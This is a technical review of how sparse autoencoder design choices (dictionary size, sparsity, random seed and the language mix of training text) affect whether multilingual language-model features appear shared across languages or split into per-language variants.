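Reading the top-activating examples leads to the opposite mistake. The strongest examples for the general feature are all plurals, in several languages, so the researcher labels it "plural nouns" and assumes that it covers Spanish. The researcher can't see the mistake from these examples, because they include only tokens on which the feature fires. The researcher labels the Spanish plural feature "Spanish plurals", which accurately describes when it fires but leaves out the general plural direction in its decoder.

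Ablation is even more misleading, though it seems like a stronger check, because it makes a shared plural direction look like separate mechanisms. Setting the general feature to zero damages plural agreement in English and French but not in Spanish, where the feature was already at zero. Ablating the Spanish plural feature damages agreement only in Spanish. Removing the plural direction itself, whichever feature supplies it, would damage agreement in all three languages.

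Chanin and colleagues saw uneven effects of this kind within English. They tried to change the model's answer by switching off the feature for a word's true first letter and switching on the feature for another letter. The edit worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would explain at least some of the failures.

A search for related features might miss the pair as well. Cao and colleagues describe the usual method, which treats feature A as the parent of feature B if A fires on nearly all the tokens where B fires. Under complete absorption, the plural feature fires on none of the Spanish plural feature's tokens, so the method would score the two as unrelated.

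### Has anyone seen this between languages?

No published study appears to have measured absorption across languages, so the Spanish example is a prediction. The standard test can't check it because it covers only English letters. Chanin and colleagues used tokens made of the letters a to z, and *AbsTopK* (2025) reports that the absorption test in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE benchmarks, trains its probe only on tokens that contain English letters. A multilingual version would need probes for a concept that exists in many languages. If it kept the ablation step, it would also need prompts in each language where that concept decides a single next token.

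*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* provides the nearest evidence, measuring how often features miss a concept in Serbian. The study selected features whose automatic labels described content and that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. It then tested them on other English paraphrases and on Serbian translations of the same sentence. At layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, the features missed 14.8% of the English paraphrases and 21.0% of the Serbian translations. At layer 53, they missed 7.3% and 30.1%, respectively. The labels did not indicate that the features missed Serbian more often.

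Most researchers would call these features shared, yet they are silent on a substantial fraction of Serbian text. Absorption might be responsible, but the study didn't examine which features fired in place of the missing ones. It also looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired only earlier in the Serbian version would have counted as a miss. The sample included only features that fired on English and Russian, which probably exaggerates the gap to Serbian somewhat.

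Absorption is probably not the main cause here. The dictionaries had 16,384 features, and Serbian makes up roughly 0.2% of web pages, according to the study. A dictionary of that size has little room for Serbian versions of many concepts, and absorption requires a Serbian-specific feature. A simpler explanation is that the model represents the concept more weakly in Serbian, so the activation falls below the feature's threshold in these JumpReLU dictionaries. Absorption should cause gaps in languages common enough to have their own features, so Spanish is a better place to look for it.

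### Architectures meant to reduce absorption

Chanin and colleagues concluded that adjusting size and sparsity would not solve absorption, and most of the proposed remedies change how the SAE is trained. The best known is the Matryoshka SAE, which *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tested on Gemma 2 2B and on a model trained on simple stories. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries. The first group of features must reconstruct the activation on its own, the first two groups must reconstruct it together, and so on up to the full width.

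In the plural example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the general feature but not the Spanish one. If the general feature is silent on a Spanish plural, that dictionary loses the plural direction and its squared error rises by 1. With the penalty weight of 0.1 from the previous section, absorption lowers the penalty by at most 0.1, so it now increases the total loss. If the smallest dictionary contains both features, absorption can lower the loss again, because the Spanish feature can supply the plural direction at every dictionary size.

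The paper reports less absorption than in standard SAEs and better results on probing and on removing chosen concepts, but slightly worse reconstruction. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a post released with a public set of such dictionaries, also predicted that they would resist absorption. Their smallest group has 128 features, probably too few to include one for Spanish plurals. The post warns of another fault, feature hedging, in which a dictionary with too few features mixes parts of related concepts into one feature. If most plurals in the training text are English, the general plural feature might pick up some of the model's English marker. It would then fire on plurals in both languages, but more strongly in English.

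Cao and colleagues compared several designs on GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features and L0 settings from 32 to 80. In their Tree SAE, the rule that ties each child feature to its parent prevents complete absorption between the two, but it doesn't protect the shared plural feature if the Spanish plural feature sits under a Spanish parent. On the first-letter test, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar absorption, and both absorbed less than a TopK SAE. The Tree SAE did better than the Matryoshka at about 6,000 features, and the two were roughly equal at larger sizes. The Matching Pursuit SAE did worse than TopK. The Tree SAE also had many dead features because of its rigid structure.

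Tying each feature's encoder and decoder weights, so that both use the same direction, takes less compute. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) mentions this as a way to prevent absorption. In the toy model, the general feature's encoder subtracts the dependent direction but its decoder doesn't, and tied weights don't allow that mismatch.

These comparisons all relied on English text or English spelling, so they show only that a design reduces absorption among English words. But multilingual research already uses Matryoshka-trained dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2, the collection for Google's Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the technique resolves certain flaws in the original Gemma Scope, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) confirms that the new dictionaries are JumpReLU dictionaries with an added Matryoshka loss.

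The Serbian study used Gemma Scope 2, whose dictionaries are trained with a Matryoshka loss designed to resist absorption, yet their features still missed up to 30% of Serbian sentences. This is weak evidence that something other than absorption contributed to the misses, because the study didn't measure miss rates in dictionaries trained without that loss. A fair test would train dictionaries with and without the loss on the same layer of one multilingual model, then compare their miss rates across languages on parallel text.

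## What changes when the dictionary is larger or sparser?

If two dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, any difference between their features comes from the dictionaries. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues first reported feature splitting in 2023 in *Towards Monosemanticity*, for which they trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer model. Leask and colleagues recount the best-known example, a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, one for the letters, one for the digits and one for base64 that encodes plain text.

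### Three sizes for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues repeated the comparison on a production model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. All three used the middle layer and the same penalty weight, and all had an L0 below 300. The San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. But the two larger dictionaries also had some features with no apparent ancestor, such as a group of earthquake features with nothing related nearby in the smallest dictionary. A Thai feature that appears only in a large dictionary could likewise have split from a feature in a smaller one, or it could cover something the smaller one left out.

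Even a dictionary of 34 million features left out much of what Claude 3 Sonnet could recall. The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many areas, yet researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Part of the reason is that about 65% of the dictionary's features were dead, compared with 35% in the middle-sized dictionary and 2% in the smallest. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features.

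The number of live features matters because a concept becomes likely to get its own feature at a frequency of roughly one divided by that number. Suppose a model has three separate directions for one concept, and English text mentions it once in 500,000 tokens of the dictionary's training data, French text once in 2 million and Thai text once in 8 million. The relation then gives these expectations:

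| Dictionary size | Live features | English feature | French feature | Thai feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1.0 million | likely | unlikely | unlikely |
| 4 million | about 2.7 million | likely | likely | unlikely |
| 34 million | about 12 million | likely | likely | likely |

The model is the same in every row, but the number of per-language variants rises from one to two to three. Someone with only the middle dictionary might conclude that English and French each have their own version of the concept and that Thai has none.

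If the model has one shared direction instead, mentions in all three languages together make up about one in 380,000 tokens, so even the smallest dictionary would probably have a general feature. Variants would appear later than the table suggests, because splitting a feature lowers the loss less than adding a new concept does, but probably in the same order, with English first and Thai last. So at any one dictionary size, common languages will tend to have more variants than rare ones, and a researcher who used these counts to measure sharing would conclude that the rare languages share more.

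To decide whether a concept had a feature, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short phrase ending in the concept and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described those features, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The team estimated frequency by searching for the word with a space on each side. That search would fail in Thai, which doesn't put spaces between words.

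The multilingual Golden Gate Bridge feature is a small piece of evidence about language in these dictionaries. It comes from the 34-million-feature dictionary, where splitting had gone furthest. San Francisco had split into eleven features there, but the bridge had not split by language, at least not completely. However, the bridge is a rare topic, and the calculation of when splitting is worthwhile suggests that rare concepts should be among the last to split.

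### What a small dictionary merges

A researcher might use a small dictionary to leave little room for variants, but its features can then mix directions that occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single feature on artificial data containing two perpendicular directions, $u$ and $v$, each of length 1. When the two occurred independently, the feature matched $u$ exactly. When $v$ occurred only together with $u$, the feature mixed the two, with a $v$ component about a quarter as large as its $u$ component. Increasing the sparsity penalty did not prevent this mixing.

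The cause is reconstruction error, as a short calculation with numbers from one of their examples shows. Let $u$ occur alone in 30% of cases and with $v$ in 10%. If the feature's direction is $d$, it captures on average

$$0.3\,(u\cdot d)^2 + 0.1\,\big((u+v)\cdot d\big)^2$$

of a total squared length of 0.5. Setting $d = u$ captures 0.40 and leaves an error of 0.10. Tilting $d$ toward $v$, until the $v$ component is about 30% of the $u$ component, captures 0.43 and leaves 0.07. The mixed feature reconstructs better, so training prefers it, although it corresponds to neither direction.

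Hedging is easy to confuse with absorption, since both distort a general feature when a narrower concept accompanies it. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues set them side by side, roughly as follows:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity penalty | reconstruction error |
| Features in the dictionary | one for each concept | one for only one of the concepts |
| Distortion of the general feature | encoder only | encoder and decoder alike |
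| Worse in | wider dictionaries | narrower dictionaries |
| Condition | one concept implies the other | any correlation, positive or negative |

Correlated concepts can make a feature look shared when it isn't. Text about the Golden Gate Bridge usually mentions San Francisco, so a small dictionary might cover both with one feature that mostly represents the bridge and partly the city. Suppose the model has a San Francisco direction that works in every language but no bridge direction for Thai. The feature could still fire weakly on Thai text about the bridge, because that text also mentions the city. Its strongest examples would all be about the bridge, and a rule that counts any firing would classify it as a bridge feature shared with Thai.

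Two language versions of the same concept merge differently. A token is rarely in French and English at once, so the activations of the French and English directions for "bridge" are negatively correlated. In the toy data, a feature for one of two negatively correlated directions picked up a *negative* component of the other, which would make an English feature look less shared than it is. The two versions merge only if their directions already overlap, but a small overlap is enough. For example, two directions with a cosine of 0.3 are about 73 degrees apart. If they occur equally often and the dictionary has room for only one feature, a direction halfway between them leaves 35% of the squared length unexplained in each language. The English direction would leave nothing unexplained in English but 91% in French, which is worse on average. The halfway feature fires at a strength of 0.81 in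 both languages, so it looks evenly shared, and only the large reconstruction error would show that the model's two directions are mostly different.

To look for hedging in language models, where an SAE feature contains parts of features missing from the dictionary, the researchers trained an SAE, added 64 new features, and trained it further. They also trained a copy without the new features on the same text. If the old features had been hedging, their decoder directions should have lost the parts that the new features could now represent. The researchers measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, minus the movement expected along random directions. In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features trained on Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far stronger at 4,096 features and below, but it never reached zero. In a separate test, they added one feature to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to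 respond to links to stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that lost most to it responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

The test covered only dictionaries of up to 65,000 features, which is small for multilingual work, and models of up to 2 billion parameters. The extent of hedging (the merging of correlated features) in larger dictionaries can therefore only be extrapolated, though the trend doesn't suggest that it disappears. Hedging also affects Matryoshka dictionaries, because their inner groups are small. *Feature Hedging* reports that giving these groups less weight in the loss improved several benchmarks but eliminated neither hedging nor absorption. Merging is therefore most likely among the first few hundred features of a Matryoshka dictionary, including any shared grammatical features found there.

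### Comparing dictionaries feature by feature

Large dictionaries split features and small ones merge them, and Leask and colleagues argue that no size in between gives the right answer. They ask whether SAEs find "canonical units", a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete and that large ones contain features that can be broken down.

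Their method for testing completeness, SAE stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checks whether reconstruction improves. They compare each feature in the larger dictionary with the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one, and in their GPT-2 dictionaries they call the feature "novel" if the cosine similarity is below 0.7. Adding novel features tends to reduce the error, so they carry information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Adding a feature above the cutoff tends to increase the error, because the reconstruction then contains the same information twice. The researchers instead use such features to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary, in groups when several resemble one another.

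A dictionary of 1,536 features had 657 that were novel compared with a dictionary of 768. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this feature fired, the smaller dictionary's error rose 0.59 above its usual level, while the larger one's rose 0.29.

Stitching could show whether a French bridge feature adds anything to a smaller dictionary that has only a general bridge feature. But the cosine cutoff would be a poor substitute for measuring the error. If the dictionary has folded a French marker into the bridge direction, and only one concept is active at the same strength as the marker, the cosine with the plain bridge direction is 0.71, barely above the cutoff. With three active concepts it is 0.95. So the same kind of folding could pass easily or almost fail, depending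 on how many concepts share the language marker.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features can be broken down by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and described each direction with about four of them. It broke an Albert Einstein feature into parts for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. If a feature's direction includes a component for a Latin initial, it should match "Einstein" better than the same name in Thai or Korean script, so the feature might fire less strongly on those scripts even if the model represents the person in the same way.

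A meta-SAE might similarly break a French bridge feature into "bridge" and "French". That would suggest that the dictionary had combined the two, but would not prove it, because two slightly different directions in the model could break down the same way. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its breakdown missed nearly half of what distinguishes one feature from another.

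The usual advice is to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. That works for steering or classification, where the researcher can measure success. It is less useful for testing whether a model shares concepts across languages, because choosing the size that gives the clearest shared features would assume the answer. The experiments covered GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B and did not include dictionaries with millions of features, but the Claude 3 Sonnet results are consistent with their findings.

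### When L0 is wrong

*Sparse but Wrong* argues that L0, which researchers usually treat as a free choice between simplicity and accuracy, has a correct value, and that a wrong value damages the features. In a toy model with 50 perpendicular directions, 11 of them active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50. At an L0 of 5, every feature mixed in positive components of directions that tended to occur with its own and negative components of directions that tended not to. At an L0 of 18, some features were also mixed, but many remained correct.

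The dictionary with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary holding the 50 true directions, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. A researcher choosing the one with lower error would reject the correct dictionary. More training doesn't help either. In a smaller toy model, an SAE that started at the true solution with L0 slightly too low moved away from it during training.

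Languages should be unusually prone to this kind of mixing, although the study didn't test them. A French marker and an English marker are almost never active on the same token, which is about as strong a negative correlation as occurs in text. In a dictionary that is too sparse, an English feature should therefore pick up a negative French component. The feature for a shared concept that comes up mostly in English text would look partly English, like the plural feature that picks up an English marker. Steering with it would change the output's language as well as the concept, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model ties the two together.

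To find the right L0 without knowing the true directions, the study averages the absolute cosine between every pair of decoder directions. Mixing makes these directions more alike, so the average should be lowest near the correct L0, as it was in the toy model. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 features, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers built on a few features also did best at an L0 near 200, across more than 100 tasks. Many published dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

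The evidence that L0 matters is stronger than the evidence for 200 as a general target. On Gemma 2 2B at layer 5, the average was nearly flat over a wide range, so we can use it to rule out very low values but not to identify the best one. At layer 12, a dictionary with an L0 of 750 showed signs of being too dense for some features and too sparse for others. In the earlier work on absorption, single first-letter features were most accurate at an L0 between 25 and 100. Different concepts may have different best L0 values, so a dictionary that describes plural number well could describe landmarks badly.

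### When only the random seed changes

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs with the same size, L0, training text and model often learn different features if they start from different random weights, which are set by the random seed. They paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize similarity, once by encoder and once by decoder. They counted a feature as common to both if the two pairings agreed and both cosines were at least 0.7. The share of common features was 42% for Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000.

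Adding more seeds only slowly reduced the share of features found in a single dictionary. Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear interpretations, so a researcher who looked at only one dictionary would have no obvious reason to doubt them. A feature that looks like a clean per-language variant may therefore be absent from a dictionary trained with a different seed.

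The overlap between seeds fell as the dictionaries grew and as L0 rose, so it was highest for small, sparse dictionaries, where hedging and mixing are worst. Agreement between seeds is therefore not evidence that the features are correct, since dictionaries trained under the same constraints can learn the same wrong features. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty also agreed more than TopK SAEs did.

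*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives a more detailed and somewhat more reassuring picture. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and an L0 of 64, and measured how often each feature of one dictionary had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The higher figure partly reflects a looser standard, which required a match only in decoder direction, and the model and layer also differed.

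Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio used to allow for the unstable features firing less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones, while they mentioned phrases for 4% of the unstable features and 32% of the stable ones.

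If that pattern holds for other languages, the features most likely to disappear with a new seed are those for word fragments in languages with little training text. Some apparent per-language variants may be such features. A variant that reappears across seeds would be better evidence of a real difference between languages, although it could still be an artifact of dictionary size or L0.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features as a group occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every dictionary, even though the individual directions differed. They interpret this as the SAE choosing different axes for the same region. For example, if the model represents a bridge slightly differently in French and English, the two activations span a plane. One dictionary might cover that plane with a general bridge feature and a feature for the difference between the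 languages, while another might cover it with a French bridge feature and an English one. The first dictionary would appear to contain one shared concept and the second would appear to contain two separate ones, even though both describe the same activations and differ only in how training began.

Starting a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often across several earlier ones resulted in fewer unstable features and nearly the same reconstruction quality. Counts of shared and per-language features in such a dictionary would depend less on chance, but the method requires training several dictionaries first.

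### How to count shared features across sizes

None of these experiments sorted features by language, so they don't show how many shared features would become per-language variants as dictionary size or sparsity changes. A direct test would change only the size or only L0, and keep the model, layer, parallel text and rule for classifying features fixed.

The eight GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues used range from 768 to 98,304 features, while L0 stays between 35 and 44, so they separate the effect of size from that of sparsity well. But GPT-2 learned from mostly English text, so it is poorly suited to questions about other languages. Gemma Scope covers the more multilingual Gemma 2 2B, with several sizes and L0 settings. However, Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the collection began from the same random seed. Agreement between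 Gemma Scope dictionaries may therefore overstate how reproducible their features are, and measuring the effect of the seed would require new training runs.

The researcher would need to choose the concepts before looking at any dictionary and record how often each occurs in each language of the dictionary's training text. Without those frequencies, a difference between a common English concept and a rare Thai one could be due to either language or frequency. For each dictionary, the researcher would then count how many of the chosen concepts have one feature that fires in all the languages, how many have per-language variants, and how many have no feature in some language. The last group needs its own count because a missing Thai feature in a small dictionary is weak evidence about the model.

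If the share of concepts with per-language variants stayed about the same across a wide range of live feature counts and L0 settings, the choice of dictionary would be an unlikely explanation for those variants. But if variants appeared one language at a time as the dictionary grew, in order of how common each language is in the training text, the percentage of shared features in a single dictionary would be hard to interpret without its size, L0 and number of live features.

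## What difference does the language mix of the dictionary's training text make?

A concept tends to get its own feature once it is common enough in the dictionary's training text, which researchers choose. They can train dictionaries on the same layer of the same model using English text alone, mostly English web pages, or equal amounts of text in dozens of languages. The resulting features may differ even if the dictionary size and L0 are the same.

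### One recipe, trained on English and on 21 languages

*Multilingual Steering by Design* comes closest to changing only the language mix. For several layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the researchers trained one JumpReLU dictionary on English Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia in 21 languages, from German and Spanish to Maltese and Tibetan. Each corpus contained 2.1 billion tokens, divided equally among the languages in the multilingual one. Both dictionaries had the same size, penalty weight, learning rate and number of training steps.

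The dictionaries were trained on only about 6% of each corpus, or roughly 123 million tokens (30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens). A multilingual dictionary would therefore have been trained on about 6 million tokens of each language.

The researchers compared the dictionaries by steering the model's output language. For each language, they took the average activation of every feature on text in that language and subtracted its average on the other 20. They then added a multiple of this difference while the model translated English sentences. They prompted the model to translate into one language, such as German, while steering it toward another, such as Arabic. They measured how often a classifier recognized the intended language, how closely the wording matched a reference translation (spBLEU), and how well the translation preserved the meaning according to a neural metric (COMET).

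| Model and layer | Dictionary | Intended language | spBLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 21 languages | 54.4 | 24.8 | 73.6 |
| | English only | 52.2 | 24.9 | 73.2 |
| | Gemma Scope | 45.0 | 15.7 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 21 languages | 57.0 | 22.5 | 73.3 |
| | English only | 60.9 | 21.0 | 71.6 |
| | Llama Scope | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

The paper's figures show large gains over the public dictionaries, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, but those differ from the new dictionaries in much more than language mix. The effect of the language mix is the difference between the new dictionaries trained on 21 languages and those trained only on English, which is small. On Gemma at layer 14, multilingual training improved language control by about 2 points and left translation quality almost unchanged. At layer 23, it improved language control by 2.6 points and translation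 quality by 3 COMET points, though both dictionaries did much worse there than at layer 14.

On Llama, multilingual training improved the translations but weakened control over the output language. At layer 13, COMET rose by 5.8 points and spBLEU by 3.9, while the intended language appeared 3.9 points less often. The paper describes the gains on Llama as smaller than those on Gemma in its main text, but as larger in an appendix caption. Llama's raw scores at these layers rose more than Gemma's for translation quality but fell for language control, so neither description fits well.

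A second task, summarizing English news articles in another language, gave mixed results too. The multilingual dictionary improved language control on Gemma at layer 14 (48.3 against 42.9) and on Llama at layer 13 (66.3 against 59.3), but did much worse on Llama at layer 15 (30.5 against 44.5). The task used only 108 articles and five languages. Each mix had one dictionary per layer, so differences of a few points could also come from the random seed.

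### Why an English dictionary can steer toward Arabic

The English-only dictionary did surprisingly well for one that saw almost no Arabic in training. The steering method explains much of this. Let $h$ be the model's activation, $w_i$ the difference in average activation for feature $i$, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $\alpha$ the steering strength. The researchers added $\alpha w_i$ to every feature, decoded the result, and then added back whatever the dictionary had failed to reconstruct in the original activation. Everything cancels except the added part:

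$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \sum_i w_i\, d_i$$

If a dictionary reconstructs activations perfectly, the steering vector summed from its features equals the model's average activation in the target language minus its average in the other languages. This difference can be computed without a dictionary. A dictionary with one bridge feature and a separate French marker would therefore give the same steering vector as one with separate French and English bridge features.

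The steering scores therefore measure how well a dictionary preserves the average difference between languages, not how it divides concepts among features. The English-only dictionary evidently preserved most of that difference. It could have done so with features that mean something else in English text. Such features would be enough for steering but of little use for counting shared features.

The steering strength also affects the comparison. The researchers fixed it at 5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma, without adjusting it by layer. An imperfect dictionary gives a shorter or longer steering vector, so part of the gap between two dictionaries may come from the lengths of their vectors. At layer 6, steering with Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind trained mostly on English, put 74% of the translations in the intended language. The new English-only and multilingual dictionaries both scored almost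 zero there, so multilingual text can't explain that gap.

### What the "multilinguality" score measures

*Multilingual Steering by Design* also proposes a way to choose the layer for steering. For each of $N$ languages, it takes the language vector $v_i$, the average activation in language $i$ minus the average in all the others, and calculates the correlation between every pair of vectors. If $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of correlations, the scores are

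$$\text{multilinguality} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_N}, \qquad \text{separability} = 1 - \text{multilinguality}$$

Multilinguality, calculated from the eigenvalues, is the share of the variation among the language vectors that lies along the first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. Separability is defined as the remainder, so the two curves in the paper's plots show the same measurement and cross wherever it equals 0.5. On the model's own activations, this happens near layer 15 in Llama and near layers 14 and 23 in Gemma. The researchers recommend steering at these layers, which were among the best of the five they tested in each model.

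A feature that fires equally in every language contributes the same amount to both averages, so it disappears from every language vector. A model could have any number of these shared features without changing its scores, so the scores don't measure how much the model shares between languages, although their names suggest they do. According to the paper's appendix, the vectors suppress features shared across languages.

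The scores also can't distinguish a dictionary that shares every concept across languages from one that splits every concept by language. Suppose 21 languages express the same concepts equally often. One dictionary has a shared feature for each concept and one language-identity feature for each language. The shared features cancel, leaving 21 language markers that don't overlap. The other dictionary has a separate version of every concept in each language, so the languages have no features in common. In both cases, every pair of language vectors has a correlation of −1/20, multilinguality is 0.05 and separability is 0.95.

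A high multilinguality score doesn't mean that the languages point in a common direction. Subtracting the other languages' average from each language forces the vectors to balance out. With equal amounts of text per language,

$$v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_N = 0$$

With unequal amounts, a weighted version of this sum is still zero, so every language vector must point partly away from at least one other. Multilinguality reaches its maximum of 1 when all the vectors lie on one line, with some pointing each way. A dictionary with a single "not English" feature, and nothing else that distinguishes languages, would score 1 because the English vector would point in the opposite direction from the other 20.

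Something like this may have happened in *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 256 dictionaries covering every layer and sublayer of Llama 3.1 8B. Its language vectors had low separability at every layer, lower than the model's own activations, and steering with it failed everywhere. The paper attributes this to both the English-skewed training text and the design of the dictionary. Without a version of Llama Scope trained on other languages, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

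### Two Llama dictionaries that differ in more than language

Comparing Llama Scope with a multilingual collection for the same model might show the effect of the training text. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) used both in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, along with dictionaries for Gemma and Qwen. They selected features that responded differently to stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. They then ablated each feature and measured how much the model's bias score changed in English, Spanish and Dutch.

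| | Llama Scope | Multilingual collection |
|---|---|---|
| Training languages | English | several |
| Features per dictionary | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Sparsity method | TopK | JumpReLU |
| L0 | 50 | about 10,827 |
| Training tokens, as listed | 800 million | 5.77 billion |
| Selected features that align with a word in the model's vocabulary | 46.9% | 8.8% |
| Average change in the bias score after ablation | −0.055 | +0.0002 |
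| Tested features with similar effects across languages | 18% | 7% |

The last row shows fewer shared features for the multilingual collection, but the L0 values also differ by a factor of more than 200. In the multilingual collection, about a third of the dictionary is active on a typical token, which is more than twice as many features as the activation vector has entries (4,096). Tumurchuluun and colleagues say they can't attribute the differences to training language or sparsity alone.

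The L0 gap alone could lower the share of language-agnostic features. If thousands of features contribute to each token, removing one usually changes little. The study calls a feature language-agnostic when its effects vary across languages by less than half of their average size. If ablating a feature changes the bias score by −0.06, −0.05 and −0.04 in three languages, the ratio of spread to size is about 0.2, so the feature passes. If the changes are −0.015, −0.005 and +0.005, the spread is the same, but the ratio is about 1 and the feature fails. A dictionary whose features have small individual effects will therefore seem to have fewer language-agnostic features, whatever text it was trained on.

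The study doesn't say which text it used to measure the L0 of 10,827, or whether that figure is an average over layers. These details hardly matter for a TopK dictionary, but the L0 of a JumpReLU dictionary can vary with the layer and the language of the text. *Multilingual Steering by Design*, which the study cites as the source of the collection, doesn't report an L0. The listed 5.77 billion training tokens also match neither that paper's 2.1-billion-token corpus nor the 123 million tokens it used, so the figures may describe a different version of the dictionaries.

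If an L0 in the thousands applies to the paired dictionaries, it would help explain why the English-only ones steered so well. A dictionary that can use thousands of directions at once can reconstruct almost anything, including text in languages it wasn't trained on. The paired dictionaries may also differ in sparsity, because the researchers gave both the same penalty weight, and the same weight can lead to a different L0 on different text. A fair comparison would report L0 for each language, measured on the same parallel text, and would adjust the penalty until the two dictionaries matched.

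### Does the most common language get the most features?

If frequent things get their own features, a dictionary trained mostly on English should have many English features. Andrylie and colleagues found the opposite in EleutherAI's dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B, using their SAE-LAPE method to count features active mainly in one language. The dictionaries learned from a sample of RedPajama-v2, a collection of web pages, with this mix of documents:

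| Language | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| English | 74.0% |
| German | 8.3% |
| Spanish | 7.2% |
| French | 6.8% |
| Italian | 3.7% |

These five languages each had fewer language-specific features than any of the other ten in the study. German had 13, while Russian had 26 even though it is not in the list. The shares count documents, so token shares may differ somewhat, but that can't explain why languages outside the sample had more language-specific features.

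Russian may still have been common enough to get its own features. According to the card for EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x*, a related collection trained on the same sample, the sample has roughly 8.5 billion tokens. Each dictionary for the smaller model has about 131,000 features. If the threshold from the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments applies here, a concept needs to occur about once in 131,000 tokens to get its own feature, or about 65,000 times in the sample. Roughly 50 of the sample's 6.4 million documents, at average length, contain that many tokens. A few mislabeled pages and some Russian quotations could supply them, so the frequency relation can't rule out a Russian language-identity feature.

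It is harder to explain why German and English have fewer. Part of the answer is that SAE-LAPE counts only features that fire on more than 10% of a language's tokens and in at least 98% of its examples. A language that is common in the training text may get many features for particular topics, styles or constructions, which would be too narrow to meet these thresholds. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English features may be more fine-grained for this reason. Two English features at layer 15 fit this suggestion, one for conversation and storytelling and the other for formal, factual writing. Both were broad enough to be counted, but slightly narrower versions would not have been.

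The decoder's fixed offset may also matter, because it can hold much of the average English activation when three quarters of the documents are English. English language-identity features are then less necessary, but features for how Russian differs from English are still necessary. This would explain the low count for English, but not the one for German.

Similarity between languages could also explain the differences, but an explanation based on the training text fits the Portuguese count better. A feature that fires on French and half as often on Italian would count as shared, which should reduce the totals of language-specific features for related languages. Portuguese is just as closely related to Spanish and Italian, yet it had more of these features than either, and it is outside the five main languages of the sample.

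The finding doesn't contradict the frequency relation for concepts in general, but it shows that a count of very broad features doesn't measure how much of a dictionary a language occupies. The finding could also come from the model, since English dominated Llama's training text as well as the dictionary's. English also had the fewest language-specific features in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but it dominates the training text of those models and dictionaries too. Running the same count on the paired English-only and 21-language dictionaries would help separate the two explanations, because both dictionaries use the same model.

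### A balanced dictionary for 61 languages

Andrylie and colleagues suggest that training on equal amounts of each language would help dictionaries learn language-specific concepts more evenly. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes dictionaries trained on nearly balanced text in 61 languages. Tiny Aya is a 3.35-billion-parameter model designed for more than 70 languages, with a general version and three regional ones. The researchers trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on layer 28 of each version, then recorded which features fired on FLORES-200 translations.

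They sorted the features by where they fired:

| Category | Rule | Features in the general version |
|---|---|---|
| Language-specific | at least 60% of firing in one language | 226 (1.4%) |
| Script-specific | at least 50% of firing in one writing system | 975 (6%) |
| Universal | firing spread widely across scripts (entropy of at least 0.70) | 12,504 (76%) |
| Mixed | none of the above | 2,640 (16%) |

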